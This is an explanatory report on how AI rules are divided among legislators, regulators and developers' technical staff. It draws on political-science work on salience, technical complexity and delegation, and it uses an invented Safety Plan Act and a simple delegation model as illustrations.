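# Who makes AI rules: legislators, regulators or developers' technical staff, and how political salience and technical complexity shift power

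## The three rule-makers, and the two forces said to move power between them

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by placing legal duties on companies that build or use AI systems. Some of these duties are simple, such as taking down a fake sexual image when the person it depicts complains. Others require developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, to plan for severe risks such as help with building weapons. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number in 2024, and that almost 150 became law.

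Elected legislators vote on AI bills, but an agency may fill in the details afterwards, or engineers at the regulated companies may supply them. Political scientists were asking who decides the rules for railroads, banks and polluters long before AI, and many of them think the answer depends on two features of an issue, its salience and its technical complexity. Salience is how much the public cares about the issue and pays attention to it, relative to other issues. Technical complexity is how much specialist knowledge it takes to predict what a rule will do.

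### Legislators, regulators and technical staff

The power to bind a private company, and to punish it for disobeying, starts with legislators. But they have little time for any one subject, and most have no training in the technologies they regulate. Legislatures do sometimes write exact numbers into law. In the 1870s Illinois capped by statute what the owners of grain elevators could charge, and the US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). *Contemporary Regulatory Policy* (Eisner, Worsham and Ringquist, 2006) uses the case to introduce the idea of regulation in the public interest. A farmer and a legislator can argue about the price of storing grain without an expert's help.

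Regulators, the officials who staff government agencies, can work on one subject for years, publish a draft, collect objections and revise. Their authority comes from the legislature, which can take it back. Delegation is a legislature's decision to let an agency or another body fill in the content of a law, and discretion is the range of choices the law leaves open to that body. That range can be wide. Lavertu (2013), in *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, describes the passage of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. One financial lobbyist estimated that the act had settled no more than a quarter of the details. The Consumer Bankers Association had stopped lobbying Congress well before the vote so that it could prepare for the fight inside the agencies.

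Developers' technical staff are the researchers, engineers and safety or policy specialists at AI companies. They know the models, see test results before anyone outside the company does, and know which tests are easy to pass for the wrong reasons. This creates an information asymmetry, in which the regulated company knows more about the technology than the government does. The staff have no authority over anyone outside the company, and they are paid by a business that a rule may cost money.

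Regulators have long used such knowledge. Eisner and colleagues describe two ways of writing an industrial rule. Under a technical production standard, the government tells a factory which equipment to install. Under a performance standard, it sets a goal, such as a certain cut in emissions, and leaves the method to the firm, assuming that the firm knows its technology best and wants to keep costs down. Company engineers therefore decide part of the rule by design, without having to lobby for it. AI companies' staff can also shape rules by commenting on draft laws, sitting on the committees that write technical standards, or writing their employer's safety framework, a published document that sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches set danger levels. A legislature can then turn that document into a legal duty.

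Presidents, governors and courts also shape AI rules. So do independent evaluators, which are bodies outside the developer that test models or check its safety claims.

### Five decisions in one rule

A rule usually has several makers, because it combines decisions that different people can take. Suppose a legislature passes a Safety Plan Act, which requires developers of frontier models to publish a safety plan and follow it. The act leaves everything else to others.

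| Decision | Who takes it in the example | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| The headline duty | Legislators | Developers must publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Who is covered | A regulator | Any developer whose model took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train |
| How to measure risk | The developer's technical staff | A test of how much the model helps with making toxins; a score above 60 out of 100 counts as dangerous |
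| Who judges compliance | An independent evaluator | Whether the developer ran the test and acted on the score |
| Who may revise the rule | A standards committee | New thresholds and tests every two years |

Now a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the act applies. Its staff run their test, the model scores 52, and the company releases it. The evaluator checks the records and confirms that the company followed its plan, so everyone has obeyed the law.

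If the regulator had instead written the test and let the model use a web browser and work for several hours, the same model would score 71 and the plan would forbid its release. The result would be reversed, even though the wording of the legislators' duty had not changed. If the company's staff kept their test but the regulator set the threshold at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the act would not apply to this model, whatever its score.

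The power to revise the threshold matters more as time passes. If better training methods let a company build an equally capable model two years later with a quarter of the computation, the new model will need only 5 × 10²⁵ operations and fall below the original threshold. Even if legislators never amend the act, it will cover less each year unless the committee lowers the threshold.

The measurement decision is the easiest to overlook, and it has already caused trouble in an older branch of AI law. Colorado's AI Act, for example, requires "reasonable care" against discrimination by automated systems. But Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible with one another.

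Suppose, for example, that a hiring program screens 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50 applicants would do the job well; in group B, 20 would. The program picks 80% of the good applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones in both groups, so it is fair if fairness means equal error rates. It picks 40 good applicants and 10 unsuitable ones from group A, and 16 of each from group B. This means 80% of the people it recommends from group A can do the job, but only 50% of those from group B. The program is therefore unfair if fairness means that its recommendations are equally reliable for both groups, so whoever chooses the definition decides whether it passes.

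Sometimes nobody can measure what a rule is meant to control. Eisner and colleagues note that performance standards for air pollution became practical only when sensors could track emissions continuously. A performance standard for frontier models needs an equivalent instrument, and until governments have their own, they depend on the people who do.

The body that formally makes a decision can also differ from the people who supply its content. When an agency copies a company's test into its regulation, the agency legally makes the measurement decision, but the company's engineers have already worked out what to measure and how. The question of who made an AI rule therefore divides into five questions, and answering each requires identifying both who had the legal power to decide and who supplied the content.

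### Measuring salience

The best-known measure of salience in the United States is a Gallup poll question that asks people to name the most important problem facing the nation. The Policy Agendas Project, an academic database, sorts the answers by subject and year, and Lavertu used this data to track 19 policy issues from 1947 to 1992. Studies of delegation more often count newspaper mentions or look for signs of interest from Congress and the president. Lavertu objects that these measures track what politicians and other elites care about, which may not interest the public. The same objection applies to the 1,200 state AI bills, which are good evidence that legislators were paying attention in 2025 but weaker evidence that voters were.

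Gallup's question also has limits. It asks people for their top concern, so someone who worries about AI but more about rent will answer "rent", and AI can stay near the bottom of the list while unease about it grows. A national percentage also doesn't show small groups who care intensely, such as parents of children whom a chatbot has harmed. And a new subject has no long record of past answers for comparison.

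The length of the series matters because salience can spike briefly after an event or hold at a steady level for years. Lavertu compared the Gallup answers with the share of provisions in 247 significant US laws that delegated power to the executive branch. Laws on issues that usually drew more attention delegated less. Stable differences between issues accounted for most of that relationship, and the level of attention at the time of enactment contributed little. Counting headlines in the month after an AI scandal measures only a spike, so on this evidence it is a poor guide to how much a legislature will delegate.

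### Measuring technical complexity

Complexity in this sense is a property of the rule, and a complicated technology does not always need a complicated rule. Image generators are complicated, but almost anyone can foresee the effects of a ban on publishing fake nude pictures of real people. To foresee the effects of a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a legislator needs to know which models are near the threshold, how fast training methods are improving, and whether computation is a decent proxy for danger.

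No opinion poll measures technical complexity, so researchers rely on experts' ratings or on proxies such as the length of a rule. Ringquist, Worsham and Eisner (2003), in *Salience, Complexity, and the Legislative Direction of Regulatory Bureaucracies*, studied how public salience and technical complexity affected elected officials' willingness to direct four US regulatory agencies through legislation between 1949 and 1996. But any rating of a whole policy area averages over very different rules. Workplace safety, for example, includes both guard rails and exposure limits for industrial chemicals. AI adds another difficulty, because many of the people best qualified to rate a rule's complexity work for the developers, who may gain if lawmakers believe that outsiders cannot understand the subject.

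Complexity is probably not a fixed property either. Cizmar's University of Maryland doctoral dissertation, *"Easy Issues" in American Politics*, argues that no issue is inherently easy and that political debate makes issues easy, though the power to reframe them has limits. If that is right, complexity is partly a product of the political contest it is supposed to explain. Complexity also depends on the choice of legal tool. A legislature that makes developers pay for the harm their models cause does not have to choose a test or threshold in advance. But Eisner and colleagues consider liability a poor tool when the damage is hard to reverse, as with death or serious injury, and frontier laws are mostly about those cases. Lawmakers who want to prevent such harm therefore still face the technical questions.

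### Gormley's four kinds of regulatory politics

The political scientist William Gormley combined the two forces in a 1986 article in the journal *Polity*. Salience and complexity can each be high or low, which gives four kinds of regulatory politics.

| | Low technical complexity | High technical complexity |
|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | Hearing-room politics | Operating-room politics |
| **Low salience** | Street-level politics | Boardroom politics |

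Gormley held that each kind has its own participants, criteria for choosing between policies, and characteristic failures, which he called pathologies. The real examples that follow are not Gormley's, and the first, third and fourth draw on the history in Eisner and colleagues.

The licensing of barbers and taxi drivers is an example of street-level politics. The work is not technically complex, and the public seldom thinks about the rules. People already in the trade do, and strict entry requirements let them keep out competitors and charge more.

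Sexual deepfakes, realistic AI-made sexual images or videos of real people, are a matter for legislators because the harm is easy to grasp and a politician can explain the remedy in a sentence. Nearly all US states have passed laws against making or sharing them without consent, according to Curl and Rozenshtein.

Railroad rates are an example of an issue that moved into the boardroom. Farmers had pressed the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, to side with them on rates. Early in the twentieth century, the farmers lost political strength, the issue lost salience, and the commission turned to the railroads for support. A 1920 law then directed it to enforce minimum rates that would keep the industry profitable. This is a standard example of regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence leads regulators to serve it at the public's expense. Eisner and colleagues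 doubt that capture is still much of a threat in newer fields such as environmental protection, where rules impose heavy costs on firms and advocacy groups can go to court.

Air pollution in the 1970s was both salient and complex, which puts it in the "operating room" category. Public attention did not guarantee a good result. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, a coalition of eastern coal operators, miners and environmentalists secured a requirement that power plants install pollution-control equipment, so plants could not meet the standard just by switching to low-sulfur coal from the West. Switching would have cleaned the air more. Voters could see that Congress had acted on pollution, but few could have known what effect the choice between coal and equipment would have.

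In *Salience, complexity and state resistance to federal mandates*, Balla and Deering (2015) later applied the scheme, classifying policies by salience and complexity to examine which US states resisted four federal laws, on health insurance, schools, elections and identity cards. Resistance varied systematically with the type of policy, and the characteristics of citizens, elected officials and specialized interest groups helped explain it. This supports the idea that different issues involve different people. It is less direct evidence about who writes a rule, because the states were reacting to laws that Congress had already passed.

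Frontier AI clearly belongs in the right-hand column of Gormley's table, for highly complex issues. Curl and Rozenshtein describe progress in AI as rapid and uneven, with abilities such as mathematics improving suddenly after years of poor results. Legislators who cannot predict what the next model will do will struggle to predict the effects of a rule about it. The row, which depends on salience, is harder to settle. The number of bills suggests the operating room (high salience), but a measure of lasting public concern might suggest the boardroom (low salience). Much of what newspapers call public concern about AI is about deepfakes, jobs or children's chatbots, which are different issues with different rules. Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the media use the single phrase "AI legislation" for all of them.

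A single frontier law may also fall into more than one cell. The main duty in the Safety Plan Act is simple enough for a campaign speech, and legislators will fight over it in public. Specialists will deal with the cut-off score on a toxin test, and few voters will hear of it. Dodd-Frank followed a similar pattern. A lobbyist for AARP, the organization for older Americans, expected consumer groups to lose the advantage of public outrage once the work moved from Congress to the agencies. If AI follows that pattern, high salience could give legislators the first of the five decisions but leave the measurement of risk to whoever has the knowledge and patience to stay involved.

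### Main AI rules and decisions, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order that requires developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results |
| May 2024 | Colorado enacts its AI Act on discrimination by automated systems; legislators later delay its start |
| August 2024 | The European Union's AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a frontier safety bill |
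| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the Biden order |
| May 2025 | The federal Take It Down Act, on sexual deepfakes and other intimate images shared without consent, becomes law |
| July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws |
| July 2025 | The European Commission publishes a code of practice for general-purpose AI models |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply |
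| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, on frontier developers |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243, on companion chatbots |
| December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, on frontier developers |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315, on frontier developers |
| July 2026 | The EU's Digital Omnibus postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems |
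| December 2026 | An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps begins to apply |

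## The view that public attention puts legislators in charge

Many political scientists think that companies have the most influence over rules the public ignores, and that elected politicians take control once voters start to care. If they are right, AI's row in Gormley's table (salience) matters more than its column (complexity). The view combines two claims: that regulated companies lose influence as salience rises, and that legislators then write more of the rule themselves instead of delegating it. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the other, because a legislature can impose the main duty over an industry's opposition and still let an agency set every threshold.

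### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper made the best-known case that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (quoted in Morgan and Ibsen, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, 2021). The book is about corporate control in Europe and Japan, including the rules on takeovers.

Officials who write takeover rules need to know how a change would affect mergers and investment, and company managers know more about this than they do. Governments also want companies to invest, so they have a reason to ask what companies need. Most politicians know little about the subject and hear nothing about it from voters, so they have no incentive to learn more and defer to people who know more.

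Governments then build this deference into their procedures by handing the question to a committee of experts. Companies appoint many of the members or send their own managers. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper argues that such committees are biased in favor of business. On low-salience issues, nobody is likely to challenge the bias unless companies disagree among themselves.

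Press coverage can break up this arrangement. Reporters and editors cover what they think people want to hear about, and no single company or government controls all of them. Even at a newspaper owned by a large corporation, a reporter who wants a scoop has a reason to expose a deal that favors business. Culpepper holds that voters can influence governments only when governments think voters are paying attention, and coverage persuades governments that they are. A minister who follows the committee's advice then risks looking like a friend of the industry just before an election. Companies have to compete with many other groups, find allies and win over the public, and they often lose.

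Morgan and Ibsen describe a Swiss case that began in 2001, when the airline Swissair collapsed and the public learned how much its managers had earned. Campaigners launched a popular initiative against "fat-cat" salaries in 2006 and gathered the 100,000 signatures they needed. Business opposed the initiative, but 67.9% of voters approved it in March 2013. Because voters made the decision by referendum, the case is better evidence that business loses when the public pays attention than that legislators gain power. The vote also came twelve years after the collapse, and most scandals leave the news much sooner.

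Technically difficult issues can still attract wide public attention. In March 2014 only 13% of British adults listed Europe among their top three concerns for the next general election. Within a few years, British membership of the European Union was the country's dominant political issue, and campaigners for leaving often drowned out the large companies that wanted to stay. Business groups and some ministers argued that the withdrawal treaty needed detailed technical work away from public view, but they could not take the issue out of public view again. Even so, Morgan and Ibsen think that the more technical an issue is, the less likely it is to attract such attention.

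Companies can also win when the public is paying attention. Swiss business associations defeated a proposed inheritance tax by warning that it would drive away investment. In Germany, banks wanted looser European rules on capital, the money of their own that they must hold to absorb losses. They deliberately drew public attention to the subject by arguing that strict rules would cut off credit to small firms. Unions and other businesses joined the campaign, and the banks got looser rules. Public attention took away the advantage the banks had as the only experts involved, but they could still make a persuasive case to voters about jobs and credit.

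### What populism changed

Culpepper returned to the argument ten years later, when populist parties were attacking experts and elites. If politicians gain votes by rejecting expert advice, companies lose one of their best resources. Populism also divides business, because large exporters and small domestic firms want different trade and immigration policies.

Business associations had weakened, and individual companies, above all the technology giants, were lobbying for themselves. A government can benefit when companies lobby separately. After the financial crisis, once British ministers made clear that they would force structural reforms on the largest banks, each bank stopped defending the industry and argued about its own structure. A government could exploit divisions among AI developers in the same way, since a rule that suits a company selling access to its models may ruin one that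 gives its models away.

High salience in one area can still coexist with closed-door bargaining in another, even under the same government. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary ran a loud nationalist campaign and imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks, but it kept its quiet arrangements with German carmakers, whose factories the Hungarian economy depended on.

Culpepper worries most about changes in the media. The mechanism depends on voters seeing roughly the same news, but outlets with different audiences increasingly cover different stories. If half the electorate never hears about a deal, politicians have less to fear from it, and business is freer to pursue its interests against majority opinion.

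Morgan and Ibsen stress that salience is not built into an issue and that campaigns and political leaders can create it. Culpepper partly disagrees, arguing that some issues, such as immigration and income tax, matter to voters in most places, though their salience rises and falls. If campaigns and leaders mostly create salience, a good campaign could make model testing under a frontier AI law an issue that voters follow for years. That will be harder if some issues consistently matter more to voters than others.

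### Whether legislators write the details themselves

Most research on political control of US agencies had examined whether control works once politicians attempt it. *Salience, complexity, and the legislative direction of regulatory bureaucracies* examined when they attempt it, and concluded that salience, measured from newspapers, and complexity both help predict how likely Congress is to direct an agency through legislation. Lavertu places the study within a near-consensus that elected officials intervene more in agencies' work when they consider an issue important.

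Lavertu's own study used Gallup answers instead of newspapers, along with a measure of delegation that the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran had built for the same 247 laws. They read a summary of each law and calculated the share of its provisions that let the executive branch change policy at its own discretion, for example by granting waivers, signing contracts or awarding grants under criteria that the agency sets. A provision that creates a new agency counts as delegating, but one that only orders an agency to report to Congress or gives it money does not.

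Lavertu then split the 19 issues into two groups. In eight of them, the typical share of people naming the issue as the nation's most important problem was zero. Laws on those issues delegated in 36% of their provisions, compared with 25% for laws on the other eleven. After adjusting for divided government and the closeness of the House vote, the gap was just over 12 percentage points, or 48% more delegation on low-attention issues. (The abstract of the published version, Lavertu (2015), in *For fear of popular politics?*, states this as 48% *fewer* delegating provisions on high-attention issues, but the percentages above imply about a third fewer.)

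The issues vary a great deal within each group.

| Issue | Typical share naming it the top problem | Average share of provisions that delegate | Laws studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | 27% | 7% | 27 |
| Defense | 12% | 38% | 8 |
| Civil rights | 6% | 19% | 17 |
| Social welfare | 3% | 12% | 15 |
| Environment | 0.2% | 47% | 20 |
| Health | 0.2% | 43% | 9 |
| Banking and domestic commerce | 0% | 30% | 11 |
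| Science, technology and communications | 0% | 42% | 6 |
| Foreign trade | 0% | 54% | 8 |

Leaving out the 27 laws on the economy raises the high-attention average to about 29% and shrinks the gap in the simple comparison from 11 points to 7. The relationship remains, however. Lavertu reports that a finer measure, each issue's typical level of attention, predicts delegation much better once the laws on the economy and defense are left out.

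A more serious problem is that issues differ in complexity as well as attention. Congress can write a tax rate or a benefit payment straight into a statute, but it needs help to set a safe level of a pollutant. That may be why laws on the environment and health delegated so much even though both are high-attention issues. Lavertu acknowledges that the comparison between issues does not account for the need for expertise, so some of the apparent effect of attention may be due to complexity.

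The environmental laws also show that a law can score high on delegation and still be detailed. Congress repeatedly rewrote the major environmental statutes between 1977 and 1990. Each time it added deadlines and instructions and took discretion away from the Environmental Protection Agency, partly because it feared that industry would capture the agency. The last rewrite, the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, ran to about 700 pages. Legislators who distrust an agency can master a very technical subject if they are willing to spend years on it.

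The measure is also limited for AI because it counts only power that Congress gives to the federal executive branch. If a law required each developer to write and follow its own safety framework, an agency would gain little authority. The law would score low on delegation, as if a confident legislature had set the rules itself, even though the developers' technical staff would have chosen most of their content.

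The study covers laws only through 1992. Farhang (2021) examined later statutes and found that Congress, in a period of party polarization and divided government, increasingly designed laws to limit the power of agencies and presidents. This fits the idea that legislators can still keep control when they want it, but it suggests that their motive is distrust between the parties. In Lavertu's data, by contrast, divided government explained almost nothing once public attention was taken into account.

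### Why a crisis may change less than it seems to

Lavertu found that attention at the time of enactment hardly mattered, which is a reason to doubt that a disaster would put legislators in charge of AI. People who expect that outcome usually imagine that a model contributes to a catastrophe, public attention spikes, people demand action, and Congress writes strict rules.

To look for an explanation, Lavertu compared attention in the three years before each law with attention in the three years after. Across issues, attention before a law passed had no reliable relationship with delegation, but attention afterwards did. On issues that usually drew attention, a ten-point rise in the share of people naming the issue after enactment went with about six points less delegation. On issues that usually drew little attention, a rise went with more delegation.

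Legislators and lobbyists can often guess whether voters will still be watching an issue in three years. The political scientist Terry Moe argued that organized groups plan further ahead than the public does and fear losing what they have won. When these groups expect an issue to stay in the news, they want the details in the statute, where a future president or an angry public cannot easily change them. If they expect people to forget, they prefer a vague law whose details they can argue over privately with the agency. A detailed statute on a salient issue is therefore not always a victory for the public, because an industry may have asked for the detail. Lavertu calls this explanation speculative, since the data measure how much attention an issue later received, not how much anyone expected. Comparisons of laws on the same issue also gave weaker and less consistent results.

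The study includes only laws that passed, 247 in all, so it cannot show how many would have failed without a crisis. A spike in attention may determine whether a law passes, and so whether companies face its main requirement. This evidence suggests that attention has much less effect on who writes the remaining details.

In a 1972 essay, the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and fades, which he called the issue-attention cycle. Experts worry about a problem for years while the public ignores it. A dramatic event then alarms people, who are confident that they can solve the problem quickly. As they learn that a solution would cost money or require them to give something up, many grow discouraged or bored, and a newer problem takes over the headlines. The old problem then gets little attention, apart from brief revivals. Downs thought that agencies and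 programs created at the peak usually survive, and that the problem keeps a higher average level of attention than it had before the cycle began. Repeated AI incidents could therefore raise the lasting level of attention to AI, even if each spike faded.

The law professor John Coffee found a similar pattern in financial regulation, which he called the regulatory sine curve. Ordinary investors are numerous and poorly organized, and each has little to gain from lobbying, while banks are few and have a great deal at stake. A crash makes investors angry enough for ambitious politicians to pass reforms over the banks' objections. When markets recover, the anger fades, but the banks keep lobbying agencies for exemptions and Congress for repeal. In 2012, Coffee concluded that reformers should legislate during a crisis because they will not get another chance until the next one.

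Far-sighted legislators could use a spike in public attention to limit what agencies do after it fades. Officials who awarded offshore drilling licenses had worked closely with oil companies for years, with little public scrutiny. Lavertu notes that after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, legislators changed the administrative arrangements to make it harder to return to that relationship once people stopped watching. Lavertu considers this kind of response less likely in general, because it requires legislators who understand how agencies work and put the public's interests first.

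### The Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is a good test of these arguments because public anger at the banks was intense and the subject was difficult. When President Obama signed it, he said lawmakers had overcome "furious lobbying". Yet the act left most of its details to the agencies, where lobbyists on both sides expected the real contest. In the Gallup data, banking had long been among the issues that typically drew the least public attention. Lavertu suggests that the industry may have preferred a vague law because it expected the public to stop watching.

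In one provision, the details left to agencies changed the effect of a number that Congress had fixed. Before the crisis, lenders had bundled risky mortgages into securities and sold them, so other people lost money when borrowers stopped paying. The act required firms that create such securities to keep at least 5% of the risk. It exempted "qualified residential mortgages" and left several agencies to define the term. In 2011 the agencies proposed to exempt only loans with a down payment of at least 20%. Lenders and home builders objected, and so did consumer and civil rights groups, who feared that the rule would shut poorer families out of the market. The final rule of 2014 dropped the down payment condition and exempted most new mortgages. The 5% requirement stayed in the statute but applied to only a small part of the market. Since consumer groups also wanted the change, this was not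 simply a case of capture.

Congress also changed the law after the crisis had passed. The original act placed banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, and in 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, as many banks had asked. Legislators had the formal power both times, but they used it against the banks when the public was furious and in the banks' favor after public attention had faded, much as Culpepper's argument predicts. A legislature that sets a threshold by statute keeps the power to revise it, but that power protects the public only if someone is still paying attention when legislators revise it.

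### Blame and gridlock

An older theory predicts that public attention will make legislators give power away to agencies. A legislator who picks a side on a contested issue makes enemies among voters and lobbyists. It may be safer to vote for a popular goal, leave the painful choices to an agency and criticize the agency later. The political scientists Morris Fiorina and Kent Weaver developed versions of this argument, known as blame avoidance, in the 1980s. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), which campaigns against broad agency powers, similarly complains that members of Congress find it easier and safer to take credit for solving a problem than to give an agency even the outline of a solution. It adds that recent Supreme Court decisions, which read vague grants of power narrowly, may force Congress to be more specific.

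The reply is that legislators also want credit, which is easier to claim for a specific provision. A member who votes to ban a dangerous product can point to the ban, while one who votes to let an agency consider the matter has less to show. Across the 247 laws, those on salient issues delegated less, whereas they should have delegated more if blame avoidance dominated. How closely the House divided over a law made no difference by itself.

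Conflict did matter in combination with attention. Among issues that usually drew attention, a rise in attention before enactment went with more delegation when the House vote was close. Lavertu concludes that legislators delegate to avoid blame when conflict is great enough, which it usually is not. The average law in the sample drew 29 votes against for every 100 in favor. The final House vote on Dodd-Frank was 237 to 192, or 81 against for every 100 in favor, so blame avoidance may explain its missing details just as well as fading attention does. For AI, this suggests that legislators will write clear rules when both parties agree on the harm and will be tempted to delegate the hard choices when they disagree.

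Attention can also stop a bill. John Lovett's research, as summarized by the Niskanen Center, found that media coverage brings more ordinary members of Congress into a debate. Their involvement generates more coverage, and party leaders find it harder to hold a majority together. If the bill fails, legislators gain no control from their interest in the subject, and existing rules and company practices stay in place.

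### Attention to AI before 2020

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether Congress followed the public's interest in AI between 2017 and 2019, before chatbots made the subject familiar. Schiff sorted about 4.9 million Twitter messages from the public and 1,477 from members of Congress by whether they discussed AI as a source of economic innovation, an ethical problem or a contest with other countries. When the public talked more about AI, Congress tended to do so afterwards. An earlier study of 100 policy topics had found no such lead by the general public. Schiff's result, by contrast, gives some support to the view that voters can get legislators' attention even on a technical subject.

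But the relationship held only for discussion of AI in general or of its economic side. More public discussion of ethics did not lead to more discussion of ethics in Congress. Yet 28% of legislators' messages on AI mentioned ethical questions, compared with 5% of the public's, so legislators seem to have taken up the subject for reasons other than public pressure.

Schiff warns that the methods offer only limited evidence of causation. They also measure what members of Congress posted, which takes much less effort than writing a statute. And Twitter users who post about AI are a small and unusual part of the electorate, so a surge in their messages is different from the lasting public concern that is associated with less delegation in the Gallup data. In those data, science and technology was among the issues that almost nobody named as the nation's most important problem, and laws on it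 delegated authority in 42% of their provisions. Unless AI becomes an issue that voters follow year after year, this pattern suggests that AI laws will state a strong main duty and leave most of the details to someone else.

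## The view that complexity puts regulators in charge

When legislators delegate the details of a rule, they usually delegate them to an expert agency. Many political scientists expect them to delegate more as a subject becomes more complex, because an agency can hire toxicologists to set limits on chemicals and engineers to inspect aircraft. In this view, known as delegation theory, legislators choose to delegate when it serves their own interests. Its proponents assume that regulators know more than legislators do, which is a safer assumption for aircraft than for frontier AI.

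### Why legislators give power away

Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compare Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it from a supplier. Working out the details of a law takes time that members could spend on winning reelection. Delegating that work saves time but gives up some control, because officials answer to the president, listen to interest groups and have views of their own. Congress chooses the mix of writing the details itself and delegating them that best serves its members.

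Airline safety is their example of a subject Congress gladly delegates. It requires expertise, and members get little credit when planes land safely but plenty of blame when one crashes. Congress and the president also want much the same thing on airline safety. But complexity alone does not lead Congress to delegate. Tax law requires expertise too, yet Congress keeps control of it because tax breaks are valuable favors to hand out. The Internal Revenue Code of 1954 had 71 major provisions and the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 had 80, and none of them delegated discretion to the executive branch.

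Even when a statute contains the details, legislators may not have worked them out. The Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930 set exact tariffs, but Epstein and O'Halloran quote two legal scholars who say Congress largely left the industries to come up with the numbers.

Once Congress has delegated power to an agency, it can oversee the agency with little effort by waiting for complaints, which the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called "fire alarm" oversight. This works well when the people hurt by a bad decision notice the damage and know where to complain. An AI developer will notice a burdensome test immediately, but the public may not learn that a test was too easy until a model has done harm. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, adds that nobody raises the alarm if an agency gives the organized groups what they want.

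### The simplest model of delegation

The basic argument can be written as a short model. A legislature sets a policy *p*, and the outcome is *p* + *ω*, where *ω* stands for everything about the subject that legislators do not know. The unknown term *ω* has mean zero and variance σ², so a larger σ² means a more uncertain subject. The legislature wants an outcome of zero, and its loss is the square of the outcome's distance from zero.

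If it acts without expertise, its expected loss is *p*² + σ², so its best choice is *p* = 0, which leaves a loss of σ².

An agency knows *ω* before it acts, but it wants an outcome of *b* instead of zero. It sets *p* = *b* − *ω*, so the outcome is always *b* and the legislature's loss is *b*². The legislature delegates when *b*² is smaller than σ², because it would then lose less from the agency's different preferences than from its own ignorance.

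The toxin test under the imaginary Safety Plan Act counts any score above a cut-off as dangerous. Suppose the legislators' best guess at the right cut-off is 60, but the right figure is equally likely to be 58 or 62. If they write 60 into the act, they will miss by two points either way, a loss of 4 when the miss is squared. An agency can find out the right figure, but its officials are a little more lenient and will set the cut-off one point too high, a loss of 1. The legislators therefore delegate the choice to the agency.

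Legislators can do better by delegating within limits. If the act forbids any cut-off above 62, the lenient officials will still choose 59 when the right answer is 58, but they will choose correctly when the right answer is 62. The average loss falls to one half. Epstein and O'Halloran think Congress routinely sets such limits, for example by letting an agency choose farm price supports only within a fixed range.

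### Adding public attention and the cost of learning

In the basic model, the public plays no part and legislators cannot learn the subject themselves. The following extension, made for this report as an illustration, adds both and uses invented numbers. Let *s* be salience, which multiplies every loss because voters punish mistakes more severely on issues they follow. Let *c* be the effort the legislature needs to master the subject, measured on the same scale as losses, after which it can write exactly the right rule and incur no loss. With σ² = 4 and *b*² = 1, the results are as follows.

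| Salience and cost of learning | Guess (*s*σ²) | Delegate (*sb*²) | Learn and write the details (*c*) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 1, *c* = 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Delegate |
| *s* = 5, *c* = 3 | 20 | 5 | 3 | Legislate in detail |
| *s* = 5, *c* = 8 | 20 | 5 | 8 | Delegate |

When few voters care, the agency's leniency does legislators little harm, so they accept it. When salience rises to 5, the same leniency harms them more than the effort of learning the subject would, so they write the details themselves. If complexity then raises that effort to 8, they delegate again, even though the public cares as much as before.

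As long as the agency does better than a guess, the legislature takes over only when *sb*² exceeds *c*. Distrust of the agency therefore has the same effect as public attention. In the last row, if *b*² doubled to 2, the loss from delegating would rise to 10 and the legislators would study the subject instead. Congress did something similar when it rewrote the pollution laws in detail because it feared that industry would capture the Environmental Protection Agency.

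In this model, complexity can favor regulators even if Congress delegates less on issues voters usually follow, as Lavertu found. The two claims conflict only if one force is much stronger than the other, and nobody has measured *s* or *c* for AI.

The model also assumes, generously, that the agency knows *ω* perfectly. If some uncertainty τ² remains after the agency has done its research, delegating is better than guessing only when *b*² + τ² is less than σ². With the numbers above, τ² must be below 3. An agency may also have to get its knowledge from the companies it regulates, a problem central to another model, by the political scientist Nolan McCarty.

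### Evidence from statutes

Epstein and O'Halloran tested the theory on 257 major US laws passed between 1947 and 1992. They started from the delegation measure that Lavertu later used, then subtracted an amount based on how many of 14 kinds of constraint each law contained, such as expiry dates, appeals and required hearings. A law that delegated in 40% of its provisions and contained seven of the 14 constraints would score 20%. On average, laws delegated in 28% of their provisions and scored 18%, so Congress usually attached conditions to the power it gave away.

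The study measured complexity by counting the hearings held by the committee that handled each law, on the theory that committees hold more hearings when they have more to learn. Laws from committees that held more hearings gave agencies more discretion. So did laws from committees with broader responsibilities, a second measure used to check the first. Discretion was about four percentage points lower when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency.

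Hearings are an imperfect measure of complexity because committees also hold them when a subject is in the news, so the count may partly reflect salience. The trend over time also fits the theory poorly. Agencies' average discretion fell between 1947 and 1992, even though government took on more subjects and harder ones. Congress delegated in a roughly constant share of provisions but added constraints, which would have counteracted any tendency of complexity to shift power to agencies.

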